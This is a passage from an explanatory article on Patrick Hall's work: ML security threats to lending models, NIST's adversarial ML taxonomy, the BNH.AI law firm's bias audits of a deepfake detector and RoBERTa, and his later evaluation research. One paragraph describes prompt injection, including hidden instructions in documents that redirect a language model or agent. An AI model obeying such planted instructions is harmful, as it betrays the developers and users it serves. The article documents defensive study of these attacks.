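Many of the defences are things a careful lender would do anyway. A test for disparate impact may reveal that someone has tampered with the training data, and a manipulated prediction may differ sharply from a benchmark model's, provided that nobody has tampered with the benchmark too. Hall also argued for interpretable models on security grounds, because an attacker with enough time may come to understand a black-box model better than the staff who run it.

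The threat often comes from inside the organisation. *Can Your Machine Learning Model Be Hacked?!* (2019), a shorter version on H2O.ai's website, describes a hypothetical small, disorganised lender where one person can change the training data, build the model and put it into service. Giving those three jobs to different people would probably protect such a lender better than any statistical test.

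Hall and colleagues warned that releasing explanations along with predictions makes it easier to extract sensitive training data. A lender can't avoid this risk by withholding explanations, because it must tell refused applicants why it refused them.

Hall wrote in the post that he was "no security expert" and that its purpose was brainstorming. He covered only traditional models, such as linear and tree-based ones, trained on fixed datasets. He gave little evidence that anyone had attacked a lender this way. In the best-known real case he cited, ProPublica's journalists built an imitation of COMPAS, a proprietary model for predicting reoffending, to examine COMPAS for bias.

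The list has nevertheless aged well for the models it was meant for. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the attack taxonomy used by NIST, the US standards agency, which still includes data poisoning, membership inference and adversarial examples (under "evasion"). Hall's inversion appears as model extraction and data reconstruction. The closest match for watermarks is backdoor poisoning, although a backdoor's trigger usually enters the model through its training data rather than the scoring code. Impersonation has no entry of its own and would probably count as a form of evasion. For predictive models, NIST also lists some attacks that Hall's six leave out, such as energy-latency attacks, which can slow a system down.

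NIST is more doubtful about the defences. Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers with enough resources can get around request limits and the detection of suspicious requests, two of Hall's main protections against copying. Differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about a single training record, protects against membership inference but does not stop an attacker from copying the model.

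Generative models, which produce text or images, are open to new kinds of attack. In prompt injection, an attacker writes input that overrides the developer's instructions. The indirect form hides the attacker's instructions in a web page or document that the system later reads. Both work because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The taxonomy also covers misuse, in which a user tries to get around restrictions on what the model may produce. The risk is greater when the model can act as an agent, because an attacker may be able to redirect its actions. A credit GBM that takes in 23 numbers and returns a probability has no prompt to attack, but a lender that used a language model to read applicants' documents would have to consider these risks.

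### From data exploration to human appeal

Hall's team at H2O.ai combined explanation, debugging and security in a single workflow in *Beyond Reason Codes* (2019), a talk dated 21 March. The workflow begins with plotting the data and setting a benchmark for accuracy, fairness and privacy. The analyst then derives simple inputs, adjusts the data for fairness or privacy if necessary, and trains a constrained or otherwise interpretable model. Ordinary accuracy checks come next, followed by explanations, debugging and a test for disparate impact. People then review and document the model before the company deploys and monitors it. Customers can appeal its decisions, and the team uses what it learns to improve the next version.

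Driverless AI already covered much of the first half. It could plot data, train monotonic GBMs, produce LIME and Tree SHAP explanations and write documentation automatically. Many of the checks in this section were still only planned. The talk lists adversarial examples, what-if analysis and explaining residuals as roadmap items, and customers had to test for disparate impact by hand.

Human appeal was the least developed step. The slide labels it "very important" and suggests, with a question mark, that each customer might need a custom version. The team also asked whether appeals could be made into a product at all.

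## Why did Hall and Andrew Burt start a law firm, and what became of it?

Hall and Andrew Burt announced their law firm in early 2020. Global Legal Post reported in *Immuta chief legal officer co-launches Washington DC-based AI legal boutique* that Hall thought data scientists had made great progress against opaque and discriminatory models, and that the biggest challenges left were "matters of regulation, governance and law". Burt was chief legal officer at Immuta, a data governance company, and had advised the FBI's cyber division.

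Burt told VentureBeat that traditional legal expertise "on its own is not sufficient" to manage the risks of AI. A lawyer may know that a lender must give a refused applicant its reasons, but not that an explanation technique can produce the wrong ones. In *Interrogating RoBERTa*, an article published by one of the firm's clients, Burt complained to Fischer that data scientists often search for the best fairness metric and apply it without understanding the legal implications. *Why this law firm only works on artificial intelligence* (Vanian, 2021) reports that Hall also saw a difference in how the two professions work. He told Burt that lawyers feel they have accomplished something if they sit in a room and talk, while data scientists feel they have wasted their time if nobody writes code.

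Burt thought the law could build on existing frameworks. He sorted the liabilities into fairness, privacy and security, and pointed to SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, as one that companies could use.

Hall is not a lawyer, and US states have traditionally barred lawyers from owning law firms with non-lawyers. Washington, DC allows it under Rule 5.4(b) of its professional conduct rules, so the founders set up there. In March 2020 Burt called DC the only place in the country with such a rule. Utah and Arizona then relaxed their own rules, and by May 2021 the firm was calling DC the first, according to its self-description as copied in TeckedIn's *BNH.AI* (2021).

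The firm launched publicly on 19 March 2020 as BNH.AI, short for "Burt and Hall". By then it had been running for just over a month and had a handful of clients, according to BigDATAwire's *New Law Firm Tackles AI Liability* (2020). Immuta incubated it, and at first both founders kept their jobs, Burt at Immuta and Hall at H2O.ai. Burt dated the founding to 2019 in *Introducing the ZwillGen Automated AI Governance Package* (2026), as does Hall's *Curriculum vitae*. Burt and Hall may be counting from when they began to plan the firm.

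### What the firm sold

BNH.AI audited clients' models, advised on how to reduce the risks it found, and wrote custom software for routine checks. Most of its early clients came to the firm before anyone had sued them. Hall and Burt (2022) explained in *Do Deepfakes Discriminate*, a presentation for the Philadelphia Federal Reserve, that the firm kept its work legally privileged where it could. Privilege can let a client withhold communications with its lawyers from an opponent, so a lender could test for discrimination with less fear that the results would become evidence against it.

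It also means that outsiders can see very little of the firm's work. The best public evidence comes from IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Burt told Fischer that IQT was the only client to share its experience of audits so openly, and that other clients often resisted them, so the published audits are probably not typical.

### Auditing a deepfake detector

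FakeFinder was IQT's prototype tool for spotting deepfakes, videos altered with AI. It combined six neural networks from public competitions. Hall and Burt asked what would happen if an intelligence agency's detector worked better for Biden than for Obama.

BNH.AI tested two of the six networks, Selimsef and NTech, on a subset of about 5,000 videos released by Facebook. The videos had no demographic labels, so the audit team assigned people to groups by eye. Brennen and Ashley admitted in *AI Assurance*, the client's account, that this might introduce its own bias. Face swaps were also a difficulty because they put one person's face on another person's body. The auditors tested Selimsef on both faces and bodies, found similar results, and tested NTech on faces only.

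They then ran three kinds of test. The adverse impact ratio compared how often the network flagged each group's videos as fake, with 0.8 to 1.25 as the acceptable range. A second set of ratios compared error rates, and t-tests checked whether differences in the networks' scores were statistically significant. The presentation's example results, which match Brennen and Ashley's description of NTech, include these ratios:

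| Groups compared | Videos flagged as fake | Genuine videos wrongly flagged | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian to White | 1.004 | 6.438 | 0.394 |
| Black to White | 0.821 | 0 | 3.488 |
| South Asian to White | 0.694 | 0 | 0 |
| Women to men | 1.035 | Undefined | 2.276 |

The South Asian ratio of 0.694 fails the four-fifths rule, and Brennen and Ashley suspected that the data had too few examples. But the network missed no South Asian fakes and wrongly flagged no genuine South Asian videos. If all the ratios come from the same run, as they appear to, the network flagged a smaller share of South Asian videos because a smaller share were fake. The published figures imply that roughly 55% of the South Asian videos were fakes, against about 80% of the White ones.

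The adverse impact ratio suits lending better, because every applicant wants approval, whereas being flagged as fake helps a person whose face someone has stolen but harms a person whose real video gets dismissed. The error rates are more useful here, and they imply that NTech wrongly flagged about 3% of genuine videos with East Asian faces and 0.5% of those with White faces. They also imply that it missed about 7% of fakes with Black faces and 2% of those with White faces, which is the kind of gap the Obama question was about.

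These results probably make the network look better than it is, because they seem to come from videos used to train it. On those videos, its average scores for correctly detected fakes differed by 2.3% between White and Black faces. On separate test videos, that gap was 10.67%, and the gap between men and women was 11.08%.

Hall and Burt concluded that deepfake detectors discriminate, "like nearly all other socio-technical AI systems", and recommended fixing the bias and investigating its causes. They also warned that without clear standards, audits in their field "often devolve into tech-washing and marketing exercises". In its part of the audit, IQT found a more basic fault that no fairness ratio would have revealed. FakeFinder could reliably detect only face swaps, a limit missing from its instructions.

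BNH.AI had a smaller part in IQT's next audit, of the language model RoBERTa. According to Brennen's *IQT Labs releases audit report of RoBERTa*, the firm defined categories of bias and drew up a general testing plan. IQT's data scientists replaced the characters' names in 13 English novels with names from other languages, then checked whether the model still recognised them as names. They found no significant bias across most of the languages they tried until they reached Saisiyat, spoken in Taiwan. RoBERTa seemed to rely on familiar groups of letters. Adding "son" to a Spanish name helped the model recognise it, while adding a few Saisiyat characters made it harder to recognise. An audit's findings therefore depend heavily on when the auditors stop testing, and a company will pay to test only a few of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

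### Planning for failures

The firm also advised companies to plan their response before a model failed. Hall and Burt published a sample checklist for this in 2020, along with two articles. The following year, BNH.AI and IQT analysed 169 AI incidents that the media had reported since 1988. About 95% were unintentional, with no attacker involved, according to slides by In-Q-Tel (2026). The causes included discrimination, user error and data drift, in which live data comes to differ from the training data.

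Given this, a lender should probably worry more about its own mistakes than about data poisoning or the other five attacks in Hall's 2019 security article. The 95% may be too high, though, because a company may never notice a successful attack and has little reason to publicise one it does notice.

IQT and the firm later built an exercise around a fictional version of FakeFinder. Participants spend more than 90 minutes role-playing the response to an incident. NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the US National Defense University, described the exercise's use in a class for military officers.

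### Work for NIST

Burt and Hall wrote *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), a report from NIST, with four people who worked there. When NIST announced the report, it said the main recommendation was to look for bias not only in software and its training data but also in the social factors that influence how people develop technology. Hall's notebooks at H2O.ai had dealt almost entirely with data, models and cut-offs. By October 2022 he and Burt were telling bankers that "there is much more to bias than datasets and algorithms".

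Their part in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in 2023, is harder to establish. NIST said the bias report offered guidance connected to the framework, so both men contributed at least indirectly. Hall did more, according to his CV, which lists a session he chaired at a 2022 NIST workshop on the framework and continuing research in support of it. The CV also includes the framework and its 2024 companion on generative AI among his publications, but with NIST as the author of both. None of this shows which passages, if any, Hall wrote.

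### From BNH.AI to ZwillGen

Hall left the firm in 2023. His CV gives only the year, but on 27 November GW Media Relations' *Media Tip Sheet* placed his work at the firm before he joined the business school's faculty. The firm changed its name to Luminos.Law between October 2022, when it still used BNH.AI, and April 2024. Hall's departure may have been the reason, since the old name stood for both founders.

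By then Burt had decided that experts working by hand could not keep up with clients' needs. He wanted to turn the firm's custom tools into a product, which meant hiring software developers and raising money from investors. Professional rules do not let law firms take investors' money, he explained in Reuters' *New AI legal risk company Luminos.AI spins off from DC law firm*. A nonlawyer had co-owned the firm, but DC's exception covers only people who work in a firm and help it serve clients, not a venture fund that only supplies money.

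Burt therefore put the software into a separate company, Luminos.AI, which he dates to 2023. It launched publicly in April 2024 with $1.7 million from investors. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, described its six products. One calculated bias using thresholds from legal precedent, which Burt called "the floor" for testing. Another, still a prototype, listed legal standards and trained an AI "judge" to check a generative system's output against them.

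ZwillGen, a Washington technology law firm founded in 2010, completed its purchase of Luminos.Law on 31 December 2024, according to Andrews in *ZwillGen acquires AI law firm Luminos.Law*, and announced it on 8 January 2025. It took on the firm's lawyers, data scientists and technology but did not disclose the price, Bloomberg Law reported in *ZwillGen Adds Artificial Intelligence Expertise From Luminos.Law* (2025). Brenda Leong, another leader of Luminos.Law, became director of ZwillGen's new AI division. Burt stayed with the software company and agreed to advise the division, JD Journal noted in *ZwillGen Expands into AI and Privacy Law with Strategic Acquisition* (2025).

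The two businesses have worked together since. On 3 March 2026 they launched the Automated AI Governance Package. ZwillGen's lawyers write a client's AI policies, vendor checks and incident response plans, and Luminos.AI's software puts them into practice. ZwillGen (2026) calls Luminos.AI independent but discloses that a ZwillGen affiliate has invested in it. In the announcements, the companies promise speed but give no figures on the accuracy of the automated assessments.

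### Hall after the firm

In 2023 Hall founded HallResearch.ai, a consultancy that audits models and trains companies' staff, and took a teaching post at the George Washington University (GW) School of Business. That May, O'Reilly published *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications*, which he wrote with James Curtis and Parul Pandey. The book returns to the subjects he worked on at H2O.ai, including constrained models, explanation, debugging, bias and security, and adds advice on how an organisation should manage them.

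Hall has also served since 2021 on the board of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful AI failures, and has become its president. On 21 November 2025 the GW School of Business (2025) appointed him its first Chief AI Officer. He is to inventory the school's AI work, lead discussion of principles for responsible use, and gather staff views on an AI award.

His job involves both promoting AI and policing it. In January, his *Chief AI Officer Report* (Hall, 2026) described a competition in which 61 students built AI agents for purposes such as fraud detection. Two weeks later, in *AI Policy at GW* (Hall, 2026), he compared the university's rules with those of a dozen others. He found that GW could strengthen its enforcement and its guidance on risky uses, for example on testing hiring tools for discrimination. He also noted that the university had not yet approved any agentic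 tools.

### Hall on generative AI

Hall gave his current views in *A Conversation with Professor Patrick Hall on Leading AI Strategy in Academia*, an episode of the university podcast Market News with Rodney Lake recorded after the appointment. He still thinks businesses should talk about AI's dangers as risk management, which he finds more practical than "AI safety" or "ethical AI". At H2O.ai he had become interested in fitting machine learning into consumer finance rules, and he was often the last data scientist in a room full of attorneys. He said this drew him towards Washington.

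He is more enthusiastic about the technology than the 2019 booklet might suggest. He said government agencies learned to distrust AI after decades of sales pitches, but their scepticism has become "a little bit of a detriment" because the technology now seems to work well. He wants every business student who wishes to write software to be able to do so with a coding agent. He said almost every group that used one did better than the best group from the previous semester. This is his impression, as their teacher, of two different classes, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the agents.

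In 2019 Hall recommended interpretable models for any use that affected people. Large language models are much harder to interpret than the GBMs he worried about then, yet in the podcast he did not ask for an interpretable one. This does not contradict his earlier advice, because a student's prototype does not make credit decisions. But his research has moved from how models work to how they behave in use.

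Hall works on ARIA, a NIST project that evaluates chatbots with ordinary benchmark tests, attacks by testers, and experiments in which people use the system and report how it went. He argued that people want to know how aeroplanes and nuclear reactors will perform outside a test, and should want the same of AI. He also co-wrote *Reality Check* with nineteen others (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025). *Reality Check* called for new ways to evaluate AI's effects in the real world, continuing the argument Hall and Burt made in their 2019 article that measures of fit miss most of what can go wrong.

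Hall's earlier interest in interpretability carried over into the scoring. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) proposed "measurement trees", in which the raw data sit at the bottom and each point above summarises those beneath it. For example, four results might be split into two groups, (1, 3) and (2, 2). If every summary is an average, both groups score 2 and so does the whole system. A reader who sees only the final 2 would miss the uneven results in the first group, but the tree shows them.

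The designer's choices still affect the score. Grouping the same four results as (1) and (3, 2, 2) gives an overall score of about 1.67, and taking the maximum at each step gives 3. Under the paper's ordering, one system ranks above another only if it does at least as well at every point where the tree summarises results, which leaves many pairs unranked. Greenberg and colleagues hoped that this openness would make scores harder to game. They conceded that, until someone adds better ways to measure uncertainty, the trees are better for describing a system than for comparing it with another.
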